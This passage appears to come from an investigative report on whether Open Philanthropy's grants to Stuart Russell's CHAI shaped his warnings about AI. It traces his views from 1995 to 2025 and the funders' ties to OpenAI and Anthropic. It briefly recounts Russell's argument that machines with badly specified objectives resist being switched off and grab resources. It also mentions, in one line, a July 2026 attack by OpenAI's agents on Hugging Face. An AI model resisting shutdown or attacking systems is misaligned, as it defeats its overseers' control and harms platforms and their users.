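Russell would also lose help with his public work. CHAI has employed a director of strategic research and partnerships and a policy fellow, and its staff have prepared advice on draft AI laws in Europe and the United States. Without them, he would have to do more of this work himself or spend less time answering governments and journalists.

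His reputation does not depend on the centre in the same way. The textbook came out two decades before CHAI opened, and Open Philanthropy chose him partly because he was already well regarded throughout the field. Since then CHAI has probably helped him to reach a wider public. In 2021 he became the first computer scientist to give the Reith Lectures, the BBC's well-known annual radio talks. Nobody can say how much he owed that to the centre rather than to the book and his earlier career, but he would keep the standing he has gained even if CHAI closed. He also has another centre to run, the Kavli Center for Ethics, Science, and the Public at Berkeley, which launched with him as its first director and AI as one of its three initial subjects.

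Russell would face the most pressure if he came to believe that the danger was much smaller than he had said. He could say so without risking his job or most of his income. But CHAI exists to solve the problem of controlling AI, and nearly all its known donors give because they think the problem is serious. He would have to explain his change of mind to them while still needing money for about 25 students.

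## Did the money shape Russell's views, or did his views attract it?

Russell warned that people could lose control of AI well before Open Philanthropy funded him, and the funder chose him partly because of those warnings. After 2016 he warned more often and asked governments for much stronger measures. The timing of that change fits advances in AI better than it fits the grants, although the grants probably helped him reach more people.

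### How to tell selection from influence

A funder and a scientist may agree because the funder picked someone who already shared its view (selection), or because the money changed what the scientist says or kept him from saying something else (influence).

If Russell's views attracted the money, we would expect him to have given the same warning, for much the same reasons, before he had any prospect of a grant. We would also expect Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant to include his opinions, and Russell to have kept some opinions that did not help its cause. If the money shaped his views, we would expect his warnings to have begun, or moved towards the funder's opinions, once he had a prospect of funding. Similar scientists without such grants should not have moved the same way at the same time.

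The hope of a grant could have influenced what Russell said even before the grant was announced in August 2016, since Open Philanthropy wrote that it had already discussed supporting his work with him several times. The earliest of these contacts with published notes seems to be the one recorded in GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014). Russell spoke to Alexander Berger, a GiveWell analyst who later became Open Philanthropy's chief executive, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student at Stanford.

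The conversation at the end of February 2014 was not an offer of funding, and Open Philanthropy did not make AI a major priority until two years later. But after the conversation Russell knew that a wealthy funder was interested in his subject, so the best evidence that the funder did not influence his views is what he published before it.

### Before anyone discussed a grant

The first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* (1995) closes with a short section headed "What if we do succeed?". In *Defining Intelligence*, a talk on the website Edge, Russell (2017) recalled thinking at the time that the benefits of success could be enormous, but that it might also cause mass unemployment, and that people might struggle to control machines smarter than themselves. He admitted that in 1994 he did not understand well why control would fail.

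He gave that account six months after CHAI's launch grant, so it would be weak evidence without the heading in the printed book. Russell had not always been a pessimist. He wrote a chess program at school in 1975, and he described his younger self as "a pretty straightforward techno-optimist".

By its third edition, in 2009, the textbook had several pages on the possibility that success in AI might mean the end of the human race. Russell and Norvig wrote that almost any technology can do harm in the wrong hands, but that with AI "the wrong hands might belong to the technology itself". Wikipedia's *Existential risk from artificial general intelligence* quotes the line as the assessment of the standard undergraduate textbook. The textbook also discussed a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that designers should build friendliness to humans into a machine from the start.

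This passage is limited evidence about Russell because Norvig shares responsibility for it, and because a few pages in a book of more than 1,100 do not show that either man considered the danger urgent. But Norvig was then director of research at Google, which had more to gain from a reassuring textbook than from an alarming one, and no funder concerned with AI risk was involved.

Russell's clearest early statement comes from *The Future of AI*, his August 2013 slides for a panel at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence. He wrote that success would be the biggest event in human history, and on the next slide added "and perhaps the last event in human history". He noted that progress was accelerating and that an industrial and military race had begun. He then asked the panel what the best and worst plausible outcomes were, and whether the solutions would be technical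 or social.

*Artificial Intelligence*, a mainstream academic journal, paid for the panel. The speakers included a former president of the field's main American society, the developer of Google's driverless car, and Anders Sandberg of the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford group that studied existential risk. A chairman's slides are meant to start an argument, so on their own they could overstate what Russell believed. But in *Human Compatible* he dates his change of mind to 2013, when he became convinced that the question might be the most important one facing humanity. That was before the GiveWell conversation and three years before the grant.

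### From the first conversation to the grant

In spring 2014 Russell repeated the warning to a much larger audience in *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*, a newspaper article he wrote with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. They wrote that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. The wording is so close to Russell's slides that he probably supplied it. They compared humanity to people who hear that a superior alien civilisation will arrive in a few decades and do almost nothing to prepare.

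The four authors complained that hardly anyone did serious research on the problem outside a few nonprofit institutes. The institutes they named included Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose advisory board included Hawking, Tegmark and Russell (Moss, 2014), and the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark had helped to found. A call for more research is in effect a call for more research money, so this is the earliest of Russell's warnings that a critic could plausibly connect with the hope of a grant.

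That November, in *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on Edge, Russell (2014) argued that the concern was a machine's ability to make high-quality decisions and had nothing to do with consciousness. He already had the argument of *Human Compatible* about badly chosen objectives and machines that resist being switched off, and he noted that such machines would also try to acquire resources. He added that when a system optimises an objective that depends on only some of the many variables it controls, it will often push the others to extreme values.

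For example, suppose a machine divides 100 units of water between a farm and a river, and its objective counts the harvest but gives the river no value. If more water always helps the crops, the machine sends all 100 units to the farm and leaves the river dry. Improving the machine does not help, because a better optimiser finds this extreme solution more reliably.

The Future of Humanity Institute reprinted much of this comment and introduced it as describing its own position. So Russell and a leading group on existential risk already agreed closely nearly two years before Open Philanthropy's grant. He had probably learned from such people's arguments, as scholars are supposed to. In another essay for Edge, in 2015, he credited Bostrom and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro with explaining the problem.

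The 2015 essay is the most important evidence on whether the money shaped CHAI's ideas. In it, Russell wrote that the combination of misaligned values and increasingly capable machines could lead to "species-ending problems". He suggested that machines could learn what people value by observing them. A household robot, for example, might learn from its owner's morning routine that she likes coffee, and then learn to help her get it without wanting coffee itself. Russell also proposed that machines avoid risks and start with very broad assumptions about what people value, so that they would consult people at length before doing anything serious.

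Russell had published the core of his research programme, including an outline of all three of his later principles, about a year and a half before the grant. He had worked on inverse reinforcement learning since the late 1990s. Open Philanthropy's money paid for people to develop the programme.

Russell also became more publicly active over the same period. In January 2015, Hawking, Elon Musk and many AI researchers signed an open letter calling for research on making AI beneficial and avoiding its pitfalls. Russell wrote the accompanying list of research priorities with Tegmark and Daniel Dewey, who later investigated some of the CHAI grants for Open Philanthropy. When Quanta Magazine (2015) interviewed Russell that spring, he had just given a standing-room-only lecture to physicists on the future of AI. By then, his goal for the field was AI that is "provably aligned" with human values.

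The prospect of funding could have encouraged some of this activity, but the technology was also changing. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, Russell discussed a program that had learned to play a video game without any built-in knowledge of aliens, bullets or even left and right. He said that if a newborn baby did that, "you would think it was possessed".

That summer the Future of Life Institute awarded Russell a grant of about $340,000, which Open Philanthropy later listed among his other funding. Open Philanthropy had helped fund the grant programme. Russell therefore received money from funders worried about AI roughly a year before CHAI opened, but he had already published his main argument.

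### Why Open Philanthropy chose him

Open Philanthropy explained its reasons in its write-up of the 2016 grant. It said Russell appeared more focused on reducing the risks of advanced AI, "particularly the specific risks we are most focused on", than any comparably senior, mainstream academic it knew of. It also considered him an effective communicator with a good reputation, which suited its aim of building a new academic field.

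Open Philanthropy is stating directly that it chose Russell for views he already held. Funders have a reason to describe their choices this way, because finding the right expert sounds better than hoping to change an expert's mind. In this case, Russell's earlier publications support the explanation. The order of events does too, since Open Philanthropy decided to make AI risk a major priority for 2016 before it began concrete discussions with Russell about a centre.

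The reasons also show what the funder expected to gain. Karnofsky had wanted leading AI researchers to take part, and Russell had both a concern that Open Philanthropy already shared and a reputation among computer scientists that the funder could not create itself.

Even if the money did not shape Russell's views, his opinion is weak evidence of what senior academics in general believed. Open Philanthropy had looked for an unusually worried senior academic, and it would have found one even if such concern were rare. Surveys of AI researchers are better evidence of how common his view is.

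### What he asked for after 2016

Russell had explained the danger before 2016, so if the grants changed his opinions, the change should be easiest to see in his proposals for dealing with it. The table compares the main ones with the dates of the direct grants to CHAI.

| Date | What Russell proposed or signed | Time since the last direct grant |
|---|---|---|
| November 2014 | Change the field's goal to AI that is provably aligned with human values; no regulation of basic research | No grant yet |
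| February 2017 | Solve the control problem; stopping AI would be extremely difficult | 6 months |
| October 2019 | Build machines that are uncertain about what people want | 3 years 2 months |
| March 2023 | Pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months | 2 years 2 months |
| October 2025 | Prohibit the development of superintelligence until it is safe and the public supports it | 4 years 9 months |

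In 2014 Russell wrote that regulating basic research seemed "both infeasible and misdirected", given how much good AI could do. Six months after the launch grant, he still did not recommend a halt. He said the alternatives to solving the control problem were to put the brakes on AI or to prevent some types of system altogether, and that doing so would be extremely difficult because intelligent machines are worth so much money.

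The two statements differ slightly. In 2014 Russell treated regulation as both impractical and a mistake, while in 2017 he mentioned only the practical difficulty. A critic could see the beginning of a shift, but Russell could have believed both at once, because the 2014 remark was about basic research and the 2017 remark was about AI systems that nobody knows how to control.

*Human Compatible* (2019) also mostly emphasized redesigning AI. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article drawn from the book, Russell argued against colleagues who thought it too early to act. He asked whether people who learned that an asteroid would hit the Earth in fifty years would wait until the last year to prepare. He had made the same argument in 2014, using aliens as the example.

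The large change came in March 2023, when Russell signed an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week earlier, while the first CHAI grant was more than six years old. This timing suggests that GPT-4's release prompted the demand more than Open Philanthropy's money did.

In July 2023 Russell told a US Senate subcommittee that AI needed its own regulator. *The Professor's Paradox* (2025) lists him among the signatories of the October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. Russell described the proposal as a requirement for adequate safety measures and denied that it was a ban in the usual sense.

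The new demands follow fairly naturally from what he had said in 2017. If people must either solve the control problem or stop building more powerful systems, and companies keep building them without a solution, the remaining choice is to stop. He may also have changed his mind about whether a halt was achievable, or decided he should ask for one even if governments were likely to refuse.

The letters are weaker evidence of Russell's personal opinions than his book is, because a signature shows agreement with a text that other people may have written. The Future of Life Institute organised both letters. It had given Russell a $340,000 research grant in 2015, so it is another possible influence on his views, alongside Open Philanthropy. But that grant was a small part of his funding, and it was nearly eight years old when the pause letter came out.

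Another check is to compare Russell with scientists who did not receive his grants. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, left Google in May 2023 and began warning that AI might escape human control. He also signed the October 2025 statement. Google had an interest in reassuring people about AI, so money is unlikely to explain his alarm. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer, became more worried at about the same time, but he is a weaker comparison because Open Philanthropy had funded safety research at his institute in Montreal.

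Hinton's case shows that progress in AI was enough to move an eminent computer scientist in the same direction in the same year, though it does not prove that Russell would have acted the same way without CHAI. When the Carnegie Council (2020), a New York institute for ethics in international affairs, asked Russell why talk about AI had exploded, he attributed it primarily to the technology.

### What stayed the same

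Russell's diagnosis of the risk from AI changed very little. He blamed fixed objectives in 2014 and still did in *If We Succeed*, a 2022 essay for the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. In that essay he again proposed machines that are uncertain about their true objective, and argued that they would be easier to control. He also used the same story in his 2015 essay and his 2017 talk, about Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who dismissed atomic energy less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction.

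Russell revised the textbook after the CHAI grant. The NZ Herald reported that he was working on a new edition in which he admitted that he and Norvig "got it all wrong". The fourth edition, published in 2020, questions the assumption that engineers can give a machine a complete and correct objective. But Russell had already criticised AI researchers in his 2015 essay for taking objectives as given and never asking where they came from.

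His tone remained fairly measured even as his audience grew. Prospect, a British magazine, contrasted his lectures with the disaster-mongering of films and of celebrities with no expertise in AI, and said he avoided both excessive optimism and predictions of doom. The 2015 essay had listed reasons for hope, such as the huge record of human behaviour that machines could learn from and the commercial value of household robots that understand their owners. *Human Compatible* also says the problem can be solved.

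### Opinions that did not help the funder

Some of Russell's opinions do little to support a funder's worries about rapid AI progress. In February 2026 he said he doubted that companies could reach human-level AI just by making existing kinds of systems larger, and he talked of an AI bubble. If he is right, the most dangerous systems may be further away than many people in AI safety fear. A scientist who only wanted to please such a funder would have little reason to express these doubts.

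These doubts are consistent with his earlier views. In 2017 Russell said that AI, unlike the nuclear chain reaction, would need more than one breakthrough. In his 2022 essay he wrote that the breakthroughs needed for general-purpose AI were much harder to predict than the next decade of ordinary progress. In both periods he argued that work on control should start anyway, since it might take longer than the remaining breakthroughs.

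His doubts about scaling are only moderately strong evidence of independence, though. Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI never required certainty that powerful systems were close, as Karnofsky's cautious 2016 estimate shows. CHAI was founded to develop a different way of building AI, so Russell may also be defending his own research programme when he criticises scaling, the approach most companies follow.

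Russell also campaigned against lethal autonomous weapons. In 2015 he signed an open letter calling for a ban, and in 2017 he helped the Future of Life Institute make *Slaughterbots*, a short film about tiny drones that hunt people. Open Philanthropy funded him because of a different danger, so the campaign shows that he had interests of his own, but it did not contradict the funder.

A public statement by Russell that the danger from AI was smaller than Open Philanthropy believed would be much stronger evidence of his independence. He appears not to have made one since 2016. This is hard to interpret, because a scientist who feared losing a grant and one who sincerely thought the danger was great would both avoid saying it.

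### What the dates cannot show

Russell held his belief before Open Philanthropy funded his work, so the money was not its origin. It is unclear from the dates whether the money helped him keep the belief, led him to state it more sharply, or made more people listen.

After 2022, expert opinion seems to have shifted towards Russell's view that the risk from AI is real, with prominent researchers such as Hinton moving closer to his position. A scientist needs no special reason to keep an opinion that respected colleagues are adopting. Suspicion that money kept him loyal to the view would be strongest if new evidence had persuaded most independent experts to abandon it while he held on. The question is more open for the years before 2022, when many AI researchers still considered the risk remote and Russell had a centre whose purpose depended on its being real.

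It is harder to judge whether the money sharpened his language. Early drafts of his book and articles would help, as would any correspondence with the funder about what he planned to publish. Open Philanthropy did pay to publicise *Human Compatible*, but only after the book was out. The grants also surrounded him with colleagues and students who had chosen to work on AI safety, and these people could have sharpened his views. A person who discusses a danger every day with others who fear it may come to speak of it more strongly, even if no donor asks him to.

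The money most plausibly widened Russell's audience, through the help of the centre's staff and his title as director of an institute devoted to AI safety. *Book Review* (2020), on Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with effective altruists, valued *Human Compatible* partly as proof that top scientists now thought AI safety worth writing books about. The reviewer considered it better for this purpose than Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), because Bostrom was a philosopher.

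Funding can change a debate without changing anyone's mind. Suppose that 5 of 100 equally eminent professors are very worried about AI, and that each of the 100 gives one public talk a year. The worried professors give 5 per cent of the talks. If a grant allows one of them to give ten talks, their share rises to 14 of 109, or about 13 per cent. Audiences then hear the worried view more than twice as often, although every speaker still believes what they did before the grant.

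## What ties Russell and his funder to effective altruism and to AI companies?

Russell has worked with organisations close to effective altruism for more than a decade, but he does not seem to have publicly called himself an effective altruist. His main funder has much closer ties to AI companies than he does. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and received a seat on its board. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, in 2021, after Open Philanthropy had awarded all three of its direct grants to CHAI. His stake has since grown enormously on paper.

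### Russell's roles

| Role | When | Paid? |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Cambridge | By 2014 | Probably not, since such boards are usually honorary |
| Adviser, Future of Life Institute | By 2015 | Probably not, but the institute also gave him a research grant |
| Speaker, Effective Altruism Global | Summer 2015 | Unknown |
| Director of a centre that BERI assists | From 2017 | No known payment to him |
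| Co-founder, International Association for Safe and Ethical AI | By early 2025 | Unknown |

The two advisory posts are weak evidence of anything beyond a shared concern, since the Future of Life Institute's board of advisers also included Stephen Hawking and the actors Alan Alda and Morgan Freeman. The $340,000 research grant and the two open letters Russell later signed make his tie to the institute more significant. Most of the money for that grant programme came from Elon Musk, who gave the institute $10 million in 2015, before Open Philanthropy funded Russell's centre, and helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year. Moskovitz and Tuna contributed about $1 million.

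In 2015 Russell joined a panel on AI at Effective Altruism Global, the movement's main conference series. He appeared with Musk, Bostrom and Nate Soares, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley nonprofit that studies AI risk. In 2020 he was a guest on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an effective altruist careers organisation that Open Philanthropy also funds. He clearly considers effective altruists worth addressing, but he has also spoken to physicists, senators and BBC listeners, and these appearances don't make him a member of the movement.

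BERI is a separate nonprofit, but its founder, Andrew Critch, also worked as a research scientist at CHAI. BERI's help went to the centre, and Russell did not need a post at BERI to receive it.

Russell's newest role is at the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which he co-founded. *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California in *Musk v. Altman*, Musk's case against OpenAI, mentions his co-founding of the association as part of his experience in the field. The order does not identify the association's funders. Its funding deserves a closer look, because relying on CHAI's donors would tie Russell to them a second time.

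### Is Russell an effective altruist?

Russell's centre has taken effective altruist money, and he shares the movement's concern about AI, but neither fact makes him a member. Evidence of membership would be something like a public declaration or a commitment to the movement's way of choosing causes.

*Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, an article in Transformer, a news site funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, reports that the Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann wrote a 2019 post titled "Why I now identify as an Effective Altruist". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed a public pledge to give at least 10 per cent of his income to effective charities, though he and his sister Daniela, the company's president, have distanced themselves from the movement. Russell is not known to have written a comparable post or signed a comparable pledge.

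Russell shares some of effective altruism's philosophy. In *Human Compatible*, he discusses how a machine should weigh the preferences of many people, and he draws on utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most good overall. Effective altruists also draw on it, but it is about two centuries older than their movement, and economists outside the movement routinely use versions of it.

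The arguments for worrying about AI also differ. In an interview with Smith (2026), *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, chief executive Alexander Berger recalled the funder's original reasoning: "It's a low probability, but a really big outcome". A 1 in 1,000 chance of killing 8 billion people, for instance, is an expected loss of 8 million lives, so someone who reasons this way could give AI priority while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely. Russell instead argues that a sufficiently capable machine with a badly specified objective will do harm as a normal result of how engineers built it. A reader could reject the expected-loss argument, as many people do, and still accept Russell's.

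The funder is uneasy about the effective altruism label. Forbes reported that Tuna prefers to "emphasize the ideas over the label", and Berger told Smith that the label has a lot of baggage. He added that many of his staff come from outside the movement, although the organisation funds much of the movement's infrastructure. According to The Chronicle of Philanthropy, Tuna has said that most of the organisation's funding partners are not part of the community either. If working for the funder or giving money alongside it does not make someone an effective altruist, neither does receiving a grant from it.

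A critic can still argue that Russell has spent years among effective altruists, and that this could affect his judgement whatever he calls himself. That is a fair concern about allegiance, but the evidence for it is his associations, which began before the CHAI grant.

### CHAI researchers at AI companies

Several of CHAI's leading members have worked for companies that build the systems Russell warns about.

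- Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley professor and one of CHAI's founding investigators, worked at OpenAI in 2016 and 2017. He then co-founded Covariant, a company that makes AI for robots, and moved to Amazon in 2024.
- Anca Dragan, another founding investigator, joined Google DeepMind in 2024 to lead its work on AI safety and alignment.
- Rohin Shah finished his doctorate at CHAI in 2020 and went to DeepMind, where he works on the safety of advanced AI.

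Some of CHAI's researchers have therefore received salaries, and perhaps shares, from firms that would lose money if governments stopped them from building more powerful models. This does not show that the companies paid CHAI itself. Dragan's job at Google also complicates Open Philanthropy's February 2025 grant to her Berkeley laboratory, because she already held it by then.

These ties give the people involved a reason to play down the danger, or at least to describe it as one a careful company can manage. Russell has instead asked for measures that would hurt his colleagues' employers. He could have an interest in protecting his former students' prospects, but calling for a ban on their employers' main project would work against that interest.

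The clearest payment to Russell from someone with an AI company is his fee as Musk's expert witness against OpenAI. Musk owns xAI, a competitor of OpenAI, and the court held that this rivalry was relevant to Musk's credibility and financial incentives. The fee came a decade after CHAI opened and is unrelated to Open Philanthropy.

### Open Philanthropy's seat at OpenAI

In March 2017, seven months after announcing the CHAI grant, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit a little over a year old. The total was more than five times the CHAI launch grant. In exchange, Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility with another director for overseeing its safety and governance work.

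Open Philanthropy (2017) said it expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than the money. It thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to encourage research on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) and analysis of future policy problems. Open Philanthropy also hoped that close involvement with a leading laboratory would raise the profile and legitimacy of work on AI risk, which had been one of its aims in funding Russell.

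OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. The write-up ends by disclosing that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

This disclosure also matters for CHAI. When Open Philanthropy made Russell's first grant, one of its forecasts depended on whether at least one of its technical advisers would think well of the centre two years later. By March 2017, at least two of those advisers worked for OpenAI. They were competent to judge the research, and nothing suggests that they judged it unfairly, but the funder's assessment of an academic centre depended partly on the opinions of people at an AI company.

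In the OpenAI write-up, Open Philanthropy also said it was often hesitant to supply too much of an organisation's budget. It was comfortable with its share of OpenAI's budget, but added that this was "less true of other grantees in this space to date". It did not name those grantees, but CHAI, with Open Philanthropy as its primary funder, fits the description.

The grant gave Moskovitz and Tuna no claim on OpenAI's later profits. It was a donation to a nonprofit, and Forbes reported in November 2025 that neither the couple nor their foundation owned any part of OpenAI. Critics who say that Open Philanthropy "invested" in OpenAI are using the word loosely. The grant did give Open Philanthropy influence through Karnofsky's board seat, which he gave up in 2021.

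People with ties to the funder remained on OpenAI's board. According to Semafor's *The AI industry turns against its favorite philosophy* (2023), three of the six directors in November 2023 had deep ties to effective altruism. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy, which funded the think tank where she was then a director. Tasha McCauley sat on the board of Effective Ventures, one of the movement's central organisations, and Adam D'Angelo was on the board of Asana, Moskovitz's software company. OpenAI had told a journalist two months earlier that none of its directors was an effective altruist, which again shows that the label is applied inconsistently.

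That month the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and investors did not know what their shares were worth. Altman soon returned. The directors were not acting to protect the company's value. There is no evidence that Moskovitz had any part in the decision, though he held shares in a rival and none in OpenAI, which a suspicious reader could see as a motive.

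### The Anthropic connection

Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI in late 2020 with several colleagues and founded Anthropic. For part of his time on OpenAI's board, Karnofsky had been overseeing a company that employed both his partner, Daniela, and her brother, Dario. He later married Daniela, and he joined Anthropic in January 2025. He works on its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei’s husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025).

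The family tie is worth a great deal of money. Transformer cites a Forbes estimate that each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 1.8 per cent of the company. At the $380 billion valuation of February 2026, that share comes to

0.018 × $380 billion = $6.84 billion

All seven Anthropic founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. One of them, Daniela Amodei, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who made AI a priority at Open Philanthropy in 2016. If she fulfils the pledge, the couple would keep about $1.4 billion of their wealth from AI.

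He could hardly have been planning for it when Open Philanthropy funded CHAI in 2016, more than four years before Anthropic existed. The renewal of January 2021 is more awkward, because the Amodeis had just left OpenAI to start their company and Karnofsky was still at Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had reportedly stopped publishing staff relationships by default in August 2017, so the public description of the renewal would probably not mention the connection even if staff had discussed it. But nobody has shown how a grant for doctoral students at Berkeley could have enriched Anthropic, which at most might later have hired some of them.

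Moskovitz invested in Anthropic as part of its $124 million funding round in 2021. By November 2025 his stake was worth an estimated $500 million, and Forbes reported that he and Tuna had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year. Tuna said they did so because they wanted any large return to go back into philanthropy and wanted to "dispel any perception of conflict of interest".

The transfer largely answers the charge that Moskovitz stands to profit personally from Anthropic. If the vehicle works as described, he cannot spend the gains on himself, although the gift may have reduced his taxes. The $500 million stake was also only about 2.4 per cent of what the couple controlled, since Forbes put his personal fortune at about $11 billion and their foundation at about $10 billion.

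The stake may be worth more now. For example, if Anthropic's value had doubled since the estimate and nobody had sold or diluted the stake, it would be worth about $1 billion.

For almost four years before the transfer, however, Moskovitz did own the shares himself while Open Philanthropy paid for research and advocacy on AI safety. During that time Open Philanthropy made two more grants for CHAI's work through BERI, totalling $1,626,160, for the computing cluster and the internships. The unexplained $600,000 increase in the 2021 grant, listed in April 2024, brings the total to $2,226,160, or about 11 per cent of everything Open Philanthropy recommended for CHAI or for Russell's book. The rest came before the investment.

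Moskovitz has other business interests in AI. His fortune comes from Facebook, now Meta, which builds AI models, and from Asana (Coacci, 2025, *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*). Asana sells AI features, and he said in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety* that the top two AI laboratories were Asana customers. Many technology fortunes now have similar ties, but these give Moskovitz a reason to want AI to spread without much restriction, contrary to what Russell recommends.

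Jaan Tallinn, who provided most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money, has a similar history. He co-founded Skype, invested in DeepMind before Google bought it in 2014, and led the 2021 Anthropic funding round that Moskovitz joined. The fund announced its $799,000 gift to CHAI in 2020, too early for the money to have come from Anthropic's growth. Some of it could have come from the sale of DeepMind, though Tallinn had also made money from Skype and other investments. He is the only known CHAI donor who had probably profited from an AI company by the time his money reached the center.

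### Does fear of AI make the donors richer?

Donors can profit from fear only if a warning somehow raises the value of an AI company. People who claim that donors do this usually have one of the following mechanisms in mind.

**Advertising.** A professor who says that AI could overpower humanity is also telling investors that it may be extraordinarily capable.

Regulation can protect large companies from smaller competitors. If a safety licence cost $10 million a year, a company with revenue of $10 billion would spend 0.1 per cent of its revenue on it, while a start-up with revenue of $20 million would spend half.

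**Reputation.** Customers and governments who fear AI may prefer the company that seems most careful. This version fits Anthropic best, because it has built much of its public image on safety.

A Semafor reporter made a version of the last argument in 2023, writing that paying lip service to safety had given OpenAI a layer of public relations cover. She also cited a study by researchers at UCLA and Princeton that found many of the AI safety community's proposals amounted to leaving companies to regulate themselves. Tuna's own views can support the suspicion too, because she seems to want AI to be safe partly so that it can grow. She has compared AI to nuclear power, which she thinks suffered because early accidents led the United States to regulate it almost out of existence. She argued that better rules at the start would have left more room for innovation.

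Russell's proposals don't fit the regulation and reputation versions well. A pause on training systems more powerful than GPT-4 would have stopped Anthropic's next models and everyone else's, and a prohibition on superintelligence would remove much of what investors in these companies are paying for. He also told senators that the industry needed a dedicated regulator, which is far from self-regulation. The advertising version is harder to dismiss. If governments refuse a proposal, the companies lose nothing, and the public may still remember that a famous scientist called their product powerful enough to end civilisation.

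Even then, Russell's influence on share prices is probably tiny. Investors can see what the models do and how much customers pay for them. Anthropic's valuation rose from $60 billion in January 2025 to $380 billion in February 2026, and it is hard to see how his warnings could have added to that rise, since he had been making them for more than a decade.

The table follows the supposed chain from his warnings to his own income.

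| Link | What is known | Is there evidence of profit? |
|---|---|---|
| Russell's warnings raise the value of AI companies | Valuations rose in the years when he was warning | No, only coincidence in time |
| Anthropic's value enriches Moskovitz | He invested in 2021, and the stake reached an estimated $500 million | Yes, on paper, until he gave it up in early 2025 |
| Moskovitz's wealth pays for grants | He and Tuna supply most of Open Philanthropy's money | No, the grants cost them money |
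| The grants support CHAI | $17.7 million directly, most of it before Anthropic had any value | CHAI benefits, but nothing ties the money to Anthropic |
| CHAI's money reaches Russell | Summer pay is possible | None on record |

Only Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic shows a clear gain, and that gain is not connected to Russell. Connecting them would require showing that the grants to CHAI increased Anthropic's value, or that Anthropic's value paid for the grants. The dates rule out the second possibility for nearly all of the grant money.

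Some campaigners make the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy's ties to Anthropic make it too gentle with the industry. Transformer reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation "because they serve Anthropic's interests". Funders turn down most applicants, for many possible reasons. Russell's experience is some evidence against her claim. He signed the pause letter in March 2023, while Moskovitz still owned the Anthropic shares, and a year later Open Philanthropy's listed grant to CHAI went up. But CHAI has received no known renewal since he called for a prohibition, though this could be a coincidence because the grant's term was nearly over by then.

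### Safety money and share listings

The link between AI wealth and safety research may soon become much stronger. In *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, Stan (2026) reported in September that the next wave of safety funding depends on Anthropic and OpenAI going public. She described independent scrutiny of the most advanced AI as becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning the budget for checking the companies would rise and fall with their share prices.

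Her figure of roughly $40 billion a year comes from Berger's interview with Smith. It is based on an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of Stripe, a payments company, that the listings would create $370 billion in new charitable assets. If donors gave away 10 per cent of the assets each year, that would be $37 billion, which Berger rounded up. The estimate covers giving to every cause, so AI safety would get only part of it. Medical research, malaria nets and political campaigns are all likely to receive some of the rest. The listings may also fail, and donors may not keep their promises to give.

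Coefficient Giving expects to give away about $2 billion in 2026, and handling a twentieth of the projected $37 billion would nearly double its annual giving. Berger denied that his organisation was "the Anthropic Foundation" and said it did not have the same personal stake in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But he also called Anthropic's potential donors "just bunch of individuals" whose plans he could not predict, and a funder hoping to advise them has a reason to stay on good terms with them.

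The problem is most serious for groups that inspect AI companies. Redwood Research received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025 and later helped investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the software platform Hugging Face. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, told Transformer that it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. Other safety groups have no published policy on gifts from employees of the leading companies.

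CHAI's direct grants all date from a period when Open Philanthropy's money came overwhelmingly from a Facebook fortune. The 2021 grant has reached the end of its term, and the next one could be funded from Anthropic shares. A grant of the same size would take about 2.4 per cent of a $500 million stake in the company. If Coefficient Giving or Anthropic's employees paid for the centre that way, Russell's research would for the first time depend directly on the value of a company he wants governments to restrain. CHAI would need to disclose this conflict of interest, which would give Russell a reason to go easy on Anthropic. Critics who cite the grants today instead accuse him of exaggerating the danger.

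## What do critics say about the money, and are they accurate?

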